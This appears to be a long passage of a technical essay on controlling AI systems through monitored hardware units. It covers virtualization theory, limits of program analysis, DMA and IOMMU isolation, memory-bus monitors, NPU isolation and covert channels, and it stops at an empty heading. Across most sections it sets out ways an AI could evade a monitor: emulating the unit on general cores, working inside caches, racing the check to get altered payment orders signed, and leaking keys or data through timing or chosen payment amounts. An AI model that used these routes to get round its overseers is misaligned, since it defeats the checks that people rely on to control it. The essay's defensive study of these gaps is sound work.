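Removing instructions from the host does little to force it to use the unit. A processor without a multiplication circuit can still multiply by shifting and adding. To find 13 × 11, it splits 11 into 8 + 2 + 1 and adds 104, 26 and 13, which gives 143. Computer scientists have designed processors with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is not positive. Given enough memory, such a processor can run any program.

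Strictly speaking, only an ideal machine with unlimited memory is universal. A real host can emulate the unit only if the emulator and the unit's entire state fit into the host's memory and storage. This limit rarely protects a small unit in an AI server, which may have terabytes of memory. A secret key protects the unit much better, because the emulator cannot complete step 2 if the host has never seen the key. Universality also puts no limit on how long the calculation takes.

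### Why arithmetic does not trap

Processors already trap instructions that affect the whole machine, handing control to a supervisor. The *Popek-Goldberg theorem* of 1974 gives a condition under which the supervisor can catch every such instruction. A designer might hope that the processor could call the monitor in the same way whenever the AI attempted the forbidden calculation.

The theorem describes a simple processor with a supervisor mode and a user mode. The state of the machine is

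$$S = (E, M, P, R),$$

where $E$ is the contents of memory, $M$ the mode, $P$ the address of the next instruction, and $R$ the base and bound of the memory that the program may use. The theorem sorts instructions as follows:

- A *privileged* instruction traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode. An instruction that the processor silently ignores in user mode does not qualify.
- A *sensitive* instruction can change $M$ or $R$, or gives a result that depends on the mode or on the program's position in physical memory.
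- An *innocuous* instruction is one that is not sensitive.

If every sensitive instruction is also privileged, a supervisor can run an operating system in user mode and keep control of the machine by trapping each sensitive instruction.

Adding two numbers changes neither $M$ nor $R$, and the sum is the same in both modes and at every address. Addition is therefore innocuous, and if it is available in user mode, it is not privileged either. The same is true of multiplication and comparison, which make up most of a fluid simulation. An overflow or a division by zero may cause a trap, but the theorem does not consider such errors. Its definition of an efficient supervisor requires the hardware to run all innocuous instructions without the supervisor's involvement. Such a supervisor can therefore have full control of the machine's memory without detecting that a simulation took place.

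Older processors in the x86 family, which most PCs and servers use, are the standard example of machines that fail the condition. Robin and Irvine (2000), in *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, checked about 250 Pentium instructions and found 17 that were sensitive but did not trap. Several let a program read registers describing the real machine when it should have seen only its virtual one.

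Another is *popf*, which loads a set of one-bit flags. As Adams and Agesen explain in *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization*, popf can change the flag that turns interrupts on and off in supervisor mode, but in user mode the processor ignores that part of the instruction and does not trap. A guest operating system might therefore try to turn interrupts off without the hypervisor detecting the attempt.

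The software company VMware got around this with *binary translation*. Its hypervisor read the guest's machine code in fragments of up to 12 instructions, shortly before the code ran, and replaced the instructions that caused the problem with safe ones. Adams and Agesen, who worked at VMware, showed the translation of a small program that tests whether 49 is prime. The translator copied all the arithmetic unchanged and altered only the instructions that jump to another place in the code or return from the program.

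VMware's method matters to the sceptical argument because it worked on a processor that failed the theorem's condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. It also matters because it let the hypervisor examine ordinary arithmetic instructions before they ran. An interpreter could examine the actual numbers too, but Adams and Agesen noted that it may need hundreds of real instructions to carry out each guest instruction.

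A designer could also build a processor on which multiplication does trap. If each trap took 1,000 times as long as the multiplication, an AI model running on that processor would be extremely slow. The AI could also avoid the trap by using shifts and additions instead of the multiply instruction.

The Popek-Goldberg theorem therefore shows that the usual way of controlling a machine does not need to intercept arithmetic, which makes it faster. It does not prove that a monitor cannot intercept arithmetic. The theorem also leaves out devices and does not treat processor time as a resource. A real supervisor can use a timer to limit how long a program runs, whatever the program is calculating. Guillotine's model cores need no trapping at all, so its hypervisor has even fewer opportunities to observe their arithmetic.

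### Recognising a function from its program

A monitor that could read every program before it ran would still have to work out what the program computes. Rice (1953) proved a general limit on this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stating that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". In an encyclopedia entry on Rice's theorem, Sakharov writes that only trivial properties of programs are algorithmically decidable.

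Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given nontrivial property, such as giving the right answer to every fluid problem. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does.

The proof relies on Turing's discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector $D$ for programs that compute the fluid function $F$. To find out whether some other program $Q$ stops on input $x$, they could write a new program $P$ that does the following with any fluid problem $u$:

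1. It runs $Q$ on $x$ and throws away the result.
2. It computes $F(u)$ and prints the answer.

If $Q$ stops, $P$ computes $F$. If $Q$ runs forever, $P$ never reaches the second step. We could therefore find out whether $Q$ stops by running the perfect detector on $P$. No procedure can determine this for every $Q$, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a useful detector. A detector could recognise the simulation programs that engineers use in practice, and return "unknown" for anything unfamiliar or reject it. The theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text or about a limited run. A monitor can compare the text with an approved fingerprint, or count steps to check whether the program finishes within a million.

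The theorem does not hold in its strict form for a real computer. A deterministic machine with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input has at most $2^n$ states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, a larger machine could therefore check what it does in every case. But a single kilobyte has 8,192 bits and about $10^{2466}$ possible states, far too many to go through.

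Programs without loops are easier to reason about but can still be hard to compare. If two such programs each take two 64-bit inputs, there are $2^{128}$ possible input pairs. Software can often prove that the programs agree without trying every pair, but nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Finite memory therefore makes a problem that is otherwise impossible in general solvable, but sometimes far too slowly to be practical.

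### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a monitor can achieve by watching a program run and stopping it just before a violation. Reference monitors, firewalls and most hardware protection work this way. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

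Let $\Pi$ be the set of all executions that a program could produce, and let $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ mean that a single execution $\sigma$ is acceptable. Schneider showed that a policy must meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it:

- The program satisfies the policy exactly when $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ is true for every $\sigma$ in $\Pi$, so the monitor can judge each execution on its own.
- If a finite execution is unacceptable, every continuation of it is unacceptable too.
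- If an execution is unacceptable, some finite beginning of it is already unacceptable.

Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*. Informally, they require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation.

A monitor can come close to requiring an action by prohibiting every alternative. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a customer has paid, the monitor blocks everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service. The monitor still cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Schneider noted that Rushby had reached the same conclusion about security kernels in 1989, with a less formal argument.

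The engineering company could use this method for its simulations. The monitor would start in a state that blocks the AI from releasing any new design, and would allow the release of a particular design once the unit returned a signed simulation of it. This rule is a safety property, and the monitor can detect the release of a design provided that it covers every way of sending one.

A ban on private simulation is more complicated, and the wording matters:

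- **"No program on the host may compute the fluid function."** A function is defined by its answers to all possible inputs, while one execution shows the answer to only some of them. The monitor cannot judge each execution on its own, so it cannot enforce exactly this policy.
- **"The host may not perform this particular sequence of steps."** This is a safety property. A monitor that saw every instruction could enforce it, but the AI could reach the same answer by other steps.
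- **"Nothing the AI sends out may depend on a private simulation."** This restricts the flow of information. Whether a message depends on a hidden result is a question about what the AI would have sent if the result had been different, so again the monitor cannot enforce exactly this policy.

If a monitor cannot enforce a policy exactly, it can enforce a stricter one, which in the extreme case allows nothing at all. For example, blocking all messages would prevent the AI from revealing anything about a private simulation, but it would also block harmless ones.

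Even some safety properties cannot be enforced this way, such as the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but time still passes, so the violation happens anyway. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. Basin (2012) later refined this analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

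Schneider also assumed that the program cannot alter the monitor or the information it receives. If a rule depends on every detail of the machine's state, the monitor has to run at every instruction, which he warned could add considerable overhead. Memory protection avoids this overhead because the hardware lets permitted accesses through and calls the monitor only for the rest. Nobody has a comparable hardware filter that picks out the instructions belonging to a fluid simulation.

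His result covers only monitors that watch a program and stop it. He left open how much more tools could achieve by analysing a program beforehand or rewriting it to include checks. Researchers have since proved that a monitor able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

### Withholding a key, data, a device or speed

Defenders of the monitored unit can accept the argument so far and still restrict some computations to the unit. To do this, they must withhold from the host something that the computation needs and the host cannot produce.

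A *key* gives the strongest exclusivity. The host can emulate the signing unit, but it would have to guess the key. Trying all $2^{128}$ possible values of a 128-bit key at $10^{15}$ guesses a second would take about $10^{16}$ years, and hardware a million times faster would still take about ten billion years. The main risk besides a leak is a better mathematical attack. For example, a large quantum computer could break many common signature schemes, though schemes designed to resist such computers already exist.

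*Data* works in a similar way until the host obtains a copy. Mickens and colleagues point out that language models often look up documents in a database before answering. If the database is inside the unit, the model has to send its query there. The unit's answers may reveal the data, however. In the formula for dye in a pipe, suppose the unit keeps only the flow speed $c$ secret. The host knows the concentrations before a step, and the unit returns the new ones. The host can then rearrange the formula:

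$$c = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} \cdot \frac{u_i - u_i^{\text{new}}}{u_i - u_{i-1}}.$$

If the cells are 1 centimetre long, the time step is 0.1 seconds, and a cell's concentration rises from 2 to 2.6 while its upstream neighbour starts at 4, the speed must be 3 centimetres a second. After one answer from the unit, the host can simulate the pipe on its own. Realistic data would be harder to recover, but each answer might still reveal something.

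Exclusivity by *device* applies when the result has to come from the physical world or change it. An emulator can reproduce a robot arm's control program without moving the arm, and it can imitate a thermometer without measuring the temperature. This protection lasts as long as the host has no other way to reach the device and no substitute for it. A device that is only a faster processor has an advantage only in speed.

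*Speed* is the only one of the four that could protect a simulation for which the host already has the program and all the data. Suppose that a large simulation needs $10^{18}$ operations. The unit performs $10^{15}$ a second, and the host's general cores perform $10^{12}$. The two times are

$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{15}} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10^{18}}{10^{12}} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

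or about 17 minutes and 11.6 days. If the company needs the result the same afternoon, the AI has to use the unit. If the AI can wait two weeks, it does not.

Speed therefore sets a price for avoiding the unit, and the price can fall in several ways:

- Twelve hosts could finish in just under a day if the work divides evenly between them.
- If general processors doubled in speed every two years, one host would need less than a day after about seven years and would match today's unit after about twenty.
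- An algorithm that needs a hundredth of the operations would take the present host less than three hours.
- A rougher simulation may be good enough. In three dimensions, doubling the length of each cell's sides reduces the number of cells by a factor of eight. With a simple method like the one for the pipe, the time step can usually double as well. The job then needs a sixteenth of the operations and takes about 17 hours.

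The comparison also assumes that the host cannot use its accelerators. An H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations a second, and at that rate could finish the job in about eight minutes, sooner than the unit would. Fluid simulations usually need more precise arithmetic, which is slower. Even so, the 1,000-fold gap would largely disappear unless the unit also controlled access to the accelerators.

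### A host that cannot run arbitrary programs

A designer who thinks the unit is still too easy to bypass could give up the general-purpose host. The most restricted replacement would be a chip whose circuits can only run one AI model. It would have no instruction memory that the AI could write to and no way to load another model. To update the model, the owner would have to replace the chip or let a trusted party change the stored weights.

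A less drastic version would use ordinary processors but run only approved programs. Guillotine's lock on executable memory partly enforces this restriction. The owner would also have to remove every interpreter, including the less obvious ones. Spreadsheets and some database languages, for example, can run programs that users write. Anderson's query-only system was an early example of such a host.

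Another option is *proof-carrying code*, in which a program's author supplies a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the host checks the proof before running the program. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because the host only checks a proof that somebody else has found, and refuses programs without one. Schneider pointed out that compilers can produce such proofs automatically for certain rules, such as limits on which memory a program may touch, if the programmer uses a suitable language. To use the method against private simulation, somebody would first have to define simulation precisely enough to prove its absence.

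El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that restriction has benefits of its own. Engineers can test a specialised component, or even prove it correct, separately from the rest of the system. They can also give it only the access it needs. For example, a model that only answers questions should receive its input and enough computing hardware, but no internet connection or file system. The paper cites the hash function SHA-256 as a successful case of specialisation. It does one thing, so researchers have been able to study it thoroughly, and a great deal of software relies on it.

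They also discuss a statistical argument for generality. Under certain conditions, a system that learns from several datasets together makes smaller errors on average than separate systems that each learn from one. They reply that the argument leaves out the amount of computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

An AI on a restricted host could still answer questions, translate and suggest code, but it could not test the code or write a new program to analyse an unfamiliar dataset. Many companies want AI agents for this kind of work, so losing these abilities would be a considerable loss for an AI operator. The restriction suits a model with a narrow job, such as checking invoices, much better than a software engineering agent.

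### Whether a neural network with fixed weights is general-purpose

Restricting the host this way does not restrict the neural network itself, which may be able to do many different tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that "general" is hard to define here. If a social media company uses a language model to translate messages, the model's purpose could be social media, translation or predicting the next token of text. They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that measure, a huge model may count as specialised if it offers only next-token prediction.

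The measure helps decide what to test, but it does not show whether the model can avoid a monitored unit, because a single type of request can contain almost any question in ordinary language. Whether the model can avoid the unit depends more on which calculations it can complete with the hardware it controls.

A typical language model produces each token through a limited series of calculations with fixed weights, which takes roughly $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations if the model uses all of its $10^{12}$ weights each time. The input changes the numbers in these calculations but cannot add an open-ended loop or load a new program. Within a single pass, the model therefore computes a fixed function and is not a general-purpose computer.

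That function might still include the forbidden one. Developers can train neural networks to approximate fluid simulations, and a large model could contain such an approximation without a separate simulation program for a monitor to find. Rice's theorem does not apply because the function is finite. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ inputs of 1,000 tokens, too many for anyone to test.

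The model becomes more like a general computer when it generates a long answer, because it reads what it has already written before choosing each new token. It can use the text as working memory and carry out an algorithm one step at a time. A model that followed simple rules without mistakes could emulate any program whose working data fitted into the text it can read, though errors and the limited length of that text would restrict it in practice.

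Speed would restrict it even more. If the model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 10 tokens for each arithmetic operation, it completes 10 operations a second, and the simulation with $10^{18}$ operations would take about three billion years. The accelerators perform trillions of operations for every token, but the model cannot redirect them to a calculation of its choice. Writing out the full simulation is therefore impractical, though a learned approximation or a cleverer method might avoid most of the work.

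Access to a programming tool removes this barrier without any change to the weights. The model can write a simulation program in a few hundred lines and run it on the host. On the general cores from the earlier example, the calculation runs at $10^{12}$ operations a second instead of 10, so it takes 11.6 days instead of three billion years. If the program can also use the accelerators, it may finish in minutes.

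An operator could therefore put the programming tool inside the monitored unit and run the model on hardware that accepts no other programs. The model would then need the unit for any large calculation it could not perform with its own weights. The unit could log each program and limit its running time and memory, even if it could not identify the program's purpose.

The model's answers could still carry programs to other machines. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that even a component with few privileges can be dangerous if other software uses its output without checking it. In their example, an attacker spreads a spam worm through a language model whose answers are sent directly as emails. Similarly, if a server elsewhere in the company automatically runs code from the model's answers, the model can use that server as its general-purpose computer.

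## Whether shared buses and memory leave a way around the unit

Withholding a key from the host works only while the key stays inside the monitored unit, and checking the network connection works only if the AI has no other way out. Both conditions depend on parts the unit shares with the rest of the server. If the host can read the unit's memory, or send data through a device the monitor does not check, the AI can avoid the monitor without breaking it.

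Two components in one machine can affect each other in many ways besides the official connection between them:

| Shared part | What can cross it |
|---|---|
| Main memory | One component reads or changes the other's data |
| Caches | One component's work pushes out the other's data, which makes the other's next access slower |
| On-chip network | A message goes to the wrong place, or heavy traffic delays other messages |
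| Device buses | A device reads or writes memory by DMA, or sends data straight to another device |
| Power and cooling | Heavy work changes the voltage or temperature, which affects sensors and clock speeds elsewhere |
| Timing | One component has to wait because the other is busy |

Direct access to memory can move gigabytes per second. Effects on timing or power carry much less data, but the sender needs no extra permission to use them, because it only has to do work it is already allowed to do. Guillotine removes many of these channels by giving its model cores and hypervisor cores separate caches, memory and buses. Most other designs keep some shared parts and restrict how each side can use them.

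### Requests that change after the check

The host usually sends a request to the unit by writing it into memory they share. Suppose the engineering company's AI writes an order to pay a known supplier $500. The monitor reads the order and approves it, and the unit's signing circuit then reads it again from the same memory. If another core on the host changes the amount to $50,000 between the two reads, the unit signs an order that the monitor never checked, and the host gets the signature without obtaining the key.

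Engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. The gap may last less than a microsecond, but the host can submit many orders and needs to succeed only once. Pausing the core that sent the request does not solve the problem if other cores or devices can write to the same memory.

The standard cure is to copy the request first:

1. The unit copies the whole request into private memory.
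2. The monitor checks the copy.
3. The signing circuit signs the copy.

The host can still change the original, even while the unit is copying it. The unit may then receive a mixture of the old and new versions, but the monitor checks that mixture and the circuit signs exactly what the monitor checked. The copy must include everything the decision depends on, so if the order gives only the address of an invoice, the unit must copy the invoice too.

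Copying costs memory and time. The unit has to read and write every byte, so copying $n$ bytes within a memory that moves $B$ bytes a second takes at least

$$t = \frac{2n}{B}.$$

Copying a payment order of a thousand bytes takes negligible time. Copying 40 gigabytes of data in an H100's memory, which moves about 3 terabytes a second, takes about 27 milliseconds. The copy would also take up half of the chip's 80 gigabytes.

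For large amounts of data, locking the original, as GuardAIn does, may be better because it avoids making a copy. But the lock has to block devices as well as processor cores, and the host cannot use that memory until the job ends.

### What an IOMMU covers

DMA gives devices a second path to memory. An IOMMU can keep them out of the unit's private memory, but only if it covers every device and the host does not control the IOMMU's permissions.

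*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) relies on both conditions to protect AI models on a phone-type chip. A small trusted hypervisor controls the IOMMU, and every device capable of DMA must be behind an IOMMU, because any device that isn't could read the protected memory. The design also assumes that the accelerator has a working reset that returns all its changeable state to known values, and that no attacker can tamper with the hardware.

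Even a correctly configured IOMMU has several limits:

- **Traffic between devices.** Accelerators can exchange data over NVLink without going through the main processor's IOMMU. Two cards on the same PCIe switch may also be able to communicate directly, depending on how the operator sets up the switch.
- **Small pieces of data.** An IOMMU usually grants access in pages of at least 4,096 bytes. If a 200-byte message shares a page with a key, a device that can read the message can also read the key.
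- **Old permissions.** The IOMMU keeps recent entries in a small cache. Until the system clears them, a device may still have access to memory that it should have lost. This is the kind of remembered check that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.
- **Permitted transfers.** The IOMMU checks the address of a transfer and ignores its contents.

The settings that direct a device's transfers also need protection. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines the module through which these settings enter NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA. Each 50-bit request to the module contains an address, a value and two control bits, but nothing that identifies the sender or its privileges.

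In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests. It forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator, including parts that control DMA, without checking whether the sender had permission. The remaining request was for an unused address.

Hasan and colleagues limit their claim to the NVDLA module. A chip containing it may not be vulnerable, because the surrounding chip may block untrusted requests before they reach the module. But the module does not check requests itself, so a company that adds such an accelerator to its own design has to provide that check. They suggest filtering requests on the way to the module, or adding the sender's identity to each request so that the module can check it.

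### Monitors that watch from outside

DMA can also help a monitor. In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) put a small computer on a plug-in card and used DMA to inspect a Linux machine's main memory for rootkits, programs that alter the operating system to hide an intruder. Unlike a detector running on the machine itself, the card did not depend on the altered operating system for its information, because it had its own processor and memory.

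Copilot worked like this:

1. While the administrators believed the machine was clean, the card computed fingerprints of the operating system's code and of an important table of addresses in it.
2. Every 30 seconds, it read the same memory and computed the fingerprints again.
3. It reported any differences over its own cable to a separate laptop, where a person decided whether the change was legitimate.

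The laptop could also check that the card was still reporting, in case an intruder had stopped it by switching off the machine or repeatedly resetting the bus.

Copilot detected all 12 rootkits in the tests within 30 seconds of their installation. Checking every 30 seconds reduced a web server's throughput by 0.84 per cent. Checking every 5 seconds reduced it by 3.8 per cent, and checking continuously reduced it by 13.5 per cent, probably because the card and the machine competed for the memory and the bus.

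The card could not pause the main processor or read its registers, and it could misread a list that the processor was changing at that moment. An intruder could also alter the operating system and restore it between checks. If a change lasts $d$ seconds, the checks are $T$ seconds apart and the intruder cannot predict them, the chance that a check catches the change is roughly

$$p = \frac{d}{T}.$$

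If checks run every 30 seconds, the chance of catching a change that lasts one second is about 3 per cent. If the intruder makes 20 such changes at unrelated times, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 49 per cent. An intruder who knows the timetable can avoid every check, so Petroni and colleagues suggested making the intervals random.

On a modern server, a card like Copilot's would also depend on the IOMMU, which determines what memory a device can reach. A host that controlled the IOMMU could block the card's reads or redirect them to harmless memory.

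*Vigilare* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2012) addressed the gaps between checks by using separate hardware to watch traffic on the host's memory bus continuously. If the processor wrote to a part of the operating system that should never change, the monitor could detect the write as it crossed the bus, even if the processor restored the old value a moment later. In the team's tests, the monitor caught all these short-lived attacks without slowing the host. A comparable snapshot monitor missed some and slowed a memory test by up to 10 per cent.

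A monitor on the memory bus misses work that stays in the processor's caches. When a core writes a value, the cache may hold it before sending it to main memory. If the core restores the original value before then, the altered one may never cross the bus. *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) lists attacks that stay in the cache as one limitation of this kind of monitoring.

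A monitor on the memory bus can't detect work done in cache, which matters even more for an AI's private calculations than for rootkits. Large server processors have hundreds of megabytes of cache, enough for a small fluid simulation and all its data. Once loaded, the simulation could run for a long time with almost no traffic on the memory bus. An accelerator with its own memory would also do most of its work where the monitor couldn't detect it.

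The traffic that a monitor does receive can be hard to interpret. It consists of addresses and values, and the monitor has to work out which of them belong to a list of running programs, a file or an AI model. Engineers call this difficulty the *semantic gap*. *RiskiM*, by Hwang, Yang and colleagues, warns that attackers can evade an external monitor by exploiting its limited view of the host.

Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) reduced the gap by adding instructions to the host's code that report its behaviour to a separate processor. They wanted to detect attacks on software whose code the owner chooses, such as the firmware that starts a machine. An AI that can write its own programs could leave the reporting instructions out, so the method would work only on a host that runs nothing but approved code.

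### Isolation inside an accelerator

If the monitored unit shares an accelerator with the AI, it also needs protection inside that chip. Feng, Feng and colleagues designed such protection in *sNPU* (2024) for the *neural processing unit* (NPU) in a phone or car, a small accelerator on the same chip as the main processor. Their design divides tasks into secure and normal ones and lets both run on the NPU at the same time.

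An ordinary IOMMU would slow the NPU because it checks each packet of data separately, typically 64 bytes at a time, and has to fetch an entry from memory whenever the right one is not in its small cache. In the team's tests, AI models lost nearly 20 per cent of their speed with a cache of 4 entries and nearly 10 per cent with 32.

sNPU avoids this by using the regular way in which AI models read memory. An NPU mostly fetches large continuous blocks of inputs and weights and writes back blocks of results. sNPU therefore stores the start, length and permissions of these blocks in a few registers, much like the base and bound in Saltzer and Schroeder's example. It checks a whole transfer before the hardware splits it into packets. A block of 65,536 bytes then needs one check instead of 1,024. The number of address look-ups fell to about 5 per cent of the IOMMU's, and the loss of speed fell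 from up to 20 per cent to 0.

The NPU's cores also have fast local memory, called a *scratchpad*, which the checks on main memory do not cover. Encrypting main memory does not protect the scratchpad, because its data has to be readable for the calculation. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, let one program read data that another had left in local memory, including parts of a conversation with a language model.

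sNPU gives each line of the scratchpad a one-bit label that marks it as secure or normal. In a scratchpad that belongs to one core, the core can read a line only if the label matches the kind of task it is running. It can overwrite any line, which also changes the label, so a normal task can destroy leftover secrets but not read them. In a scratchpad that several cores share, a core running a normal task cannot read or write a secure line at all.

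The cores exchange intermediate results over an on-chip network. The start of each message includes the sender's label, and the receiving core rejects the message if that label does not match its own. Before a secure task starts, trusted software also checks that the driver has assigned it the right arrangement of cores. If the task expects a square of four cores and the driver assigns a row of four, some results could go to cores outside the task.

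The circuits that sNPU adds take up less than 1 per cent of the hardware, and the driver can remain untrusted. The trusted software has 12,854 lines of code, most of them for encryption, while the driver for NVDLA alone has 631,063. The trusted software is still long to verify, but it comes much closer to Anderson's requirement than the whole driver would.

Feng and colleagues got their speed results by simulating a chip with a memory bandwidth of 16 gigabytes a second, less than a hundredth of an H100's, and testing six older AI models on it. They did not count the time needed to copy and decrypt a model before it runs. They also excluded side channels and physical attacks of the kind that DDRop and TEE.fail demonstrated. The fall from 20 per cent to 0 therefore covers only the overhead of access checks, and closing the remaining paths would add overhead.

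All these labels and tables work only if memory keeps the values the hardware writes to it. GPUHammer and GPUThor, GPU memory-fault studies from 2025 and 2026, showed that isolation can fail if stored values change without a write, even when every access check works correctly.

### What a proof about the on-chip network covers

The network that connects the parts of a chip is part of the trusted computing base. If it loses a message or sends it to the wrong place, the monitor may never receive a request it should have checked. *NoC-Out* (Kurze, Farka and Ertel, 2026) describes a generator for such networks, built at the Barkhausen Institut, where the M3 chips also come from. A designer chooses the number of dimensions and the size of each, and the generator produces a network and a mathematical proof that the network behaves as specified.

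Checking every possible state would take far too long. Even a network of two by two routers that carries one bit at a time has $2^{36}$ states, about 69 billion. Kurze and colleagues instead gave a single proof of their result that covers every network the generator can produce.

Their main theorem is that every message that enters the network eventually reaches its destination. The proof has three main parts:

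- **Each step brings the message closer.** If $d$ is the number of steps left to the destination, the routing rule always chooses a next router for which
$$d_{\text{next}} + 1 = d_{\text{here}}.$$
- **Every message gets a turn.** When several messages need the same connection, the router changes their priority after each choice, so a waiting message moves closer to the front.
- **Messages cannot all block one another.** In a ring, each message might be waiting for the next one to move. A second set of channels breaks the circle.

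The proof assumes that every core accepts incoming messages immediately. This may not hold if an AI controls one of the cores, because a core that stopped accepting messages could block the network for others, including the monitor. A small trusted circuit in front of the core, like M3's communication unit, might solve this by accepting and discarding messages that the core refuses.

The proof also does not fully cover the fastest version of the hardware. The compiler that turns the design into circuits normally adds logic to handle conflicting operations, and this logic slows the network more as it grows. Kurze and colleagues proved that such conflicts cannot occur in their design, so they turned the added logic off, which shortened the slowest path through the circuits by about a factor of ten. But the existing proof that the compiler works correctly does not cover this setting, and extending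 it would require a considerable redesign.

The theorem concerns message delivery and does not limit who may send a message to whom. A network that satisfies it would deliver forbidden messages as reliably as permitted ones, so a designer would still have to add filters like M3's to force traffic through a monitor. The theorem also allows any finite delay. Heavy traffic from one core may delay another core's messages, and the two can use that delay to communicate.

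### Covert channels and confinement

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. The program might save the data in a file or send it in a message, and a supervisor can block both. But it might also hide the data in the customer's bill, or vary its use of the processor and disks so that another program can detect the pattern. Lampson called this last kind of path a *covert channel*, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

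In a simple covert channel, the sender keeps a shared component busy to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0. The receiver reads each bit from how long its own work takes. Access checks don't block this channel because each program uses only resources it is allowed to use.

An AI could use such a channel to bypass the monitor and send information to an accomplice elsewhere. More seriously, the unit could accidentally leak its key to the host through the timing of its work, and the host could then sign payments itself.

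The danger depends on the speed of the channel and on the size of the secret. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 bits a second without errors. In a day, it can carry

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 86{,}400}{8} = 10{,}800{,}000 \text{ bytes} = 10.8 \text{ MB}.$$

| Information | Size | Time at 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | 256 bits | About a quarter of a second |
| Short simulation program | 10 kilobytes | 80 seconds |
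| Large document | 1 megabyte | A little over 2 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | About 250 years |

At a million bits a second, leaking a terabyte would take about three months, so the weights of a large model are fairly safe from this channel unless an attacker can use many channels at once or find a much faster one. Keys and programs are not safe even if the operator slows the channel to one bit a second, because a 256-bit key would still leak in just over four minutes.

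To keep the host from receiving the whole key within a year, the operator would have to limit the leak to less than one bit every 34 hours. Replacing the key every hour would relax that limit to one bit every 14 seconds. The limit should be lower, because an attacker who knows most of a key may be able to guess the rest. It is better to design the signing circuit so that its timing does not depend on the key.

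To deal with covert channels, Lampson suggested that a supervisor could isolate the program completely, or make its visible use of the machine follow a pattern the customer chose, for example by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. He recognised that this could be inefficient. A more efficient option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate, which is reasonable for protecting a terabyte of weights but much less so for protecting a key.

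### Partitioning, clearing and separating

Designers have three main ways to reduce unwanted contact between an AI and a monitored unit on one machine. They can give each side a fixed share of a component, clear it whenever its use passes from one side to the other, or give each side its own hardware.

| Method | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | Access to the other side's share, and competition for space in it | Parts that the two still share, such as connections and power | Capacity that one side cannot lend to the other |
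| Clearing state | Data and traces that one task leaves for the next | Effects between tasks that run at the same time | Time to save, clear and restore the state at each change |
| Physical separation | Contact through memory, caches and buses, as far as each side has its own | The permitted connection, and any common power or cooling | Additional hardware, and slower exchange of data |

The sNPU tests give some idea of the first two drawbacks. When the researchers divided the scratchpad into fixed shares, some models hardly slowed down, while the speed of others, such as the language model BERT, depended heavily on the size of their share. No single division suited every pair of models. Clearing the scratchpad after every small piece of work slowed the models by about 25 per cent. Clearing it less often slowed them only slightly, but urgent tasks had to wait longer.

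Separation also leaves hardware idle. Feng and colleagues found that most AI tasks used less than half the arithmetic capacity of one of Google's accelerator cores, which is why operators like to run several tasks on one chip. A unit that needed its own data-centre GPU would therefore be expensive. Separating a signing unit costs little, because a cheap chip with its own memory can handle many payment orders. The chip also doesn't need DMA to the host's memory, because the host can send it each order over a narrow connection.

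Even that connection can carry hidden information. Suppose the company's AI can choose freely among 1,024 acceptable amounts for each payment. Its choice can then tell the supplier

$$\log_2 1{,}024 = 10 \text{ bits}.$$

With 100 payments a day, the AI could send 1,000 bits a day, enough for three 256-bit keys, and the monitor would have approved every order. The company could reduce this by requiring each amount to match an invoice, so that the AI could not choose the amounts.

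## Whether the machine can be made to wait for the check

A monitor on the host's only path to the outside world cannot stop a payment order that reaches the bank before the monitor has finished checking it. To enforce a rule, the hardware has to hold each request, and any work that depends on it, until the check is finished. Waiting slows the host, so designers often let it run ahead of the check. How far it can safely run ahead depends on the harm they want to prevent.

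### Checking before, alongside or afterwards

If the monitor checks *before* an action, the action waits until the monitor approves it. Only this timing can prevent harm that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential design to a competitor. The engineering company's signing unit, for example, gives the AI no signature until the monitor has approved the order.

If the monitor checks *alongside* the host, the host keeps working while the monitor catches up, but must wait at set points, such as before sending a message. This can still stop harm from leaving the machine, but it does not stop anything that happens between two waiting points. For example, a private fluid simulation could finish in that time, and the AI would have the answer even if the monitor blocked every message about it.

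A monitor that checks *afterwards*, as Copilot did with its 30-second memory checks, never delays the host. It can stop an action from happening again, and the company may be able to reverse some of the damage. For example, a bank can sometimes recall a payment, and the company can replace a leaked key, but the company cannot take back a document that somebody has already read.

### Interrupts, stalls and watchdog timers

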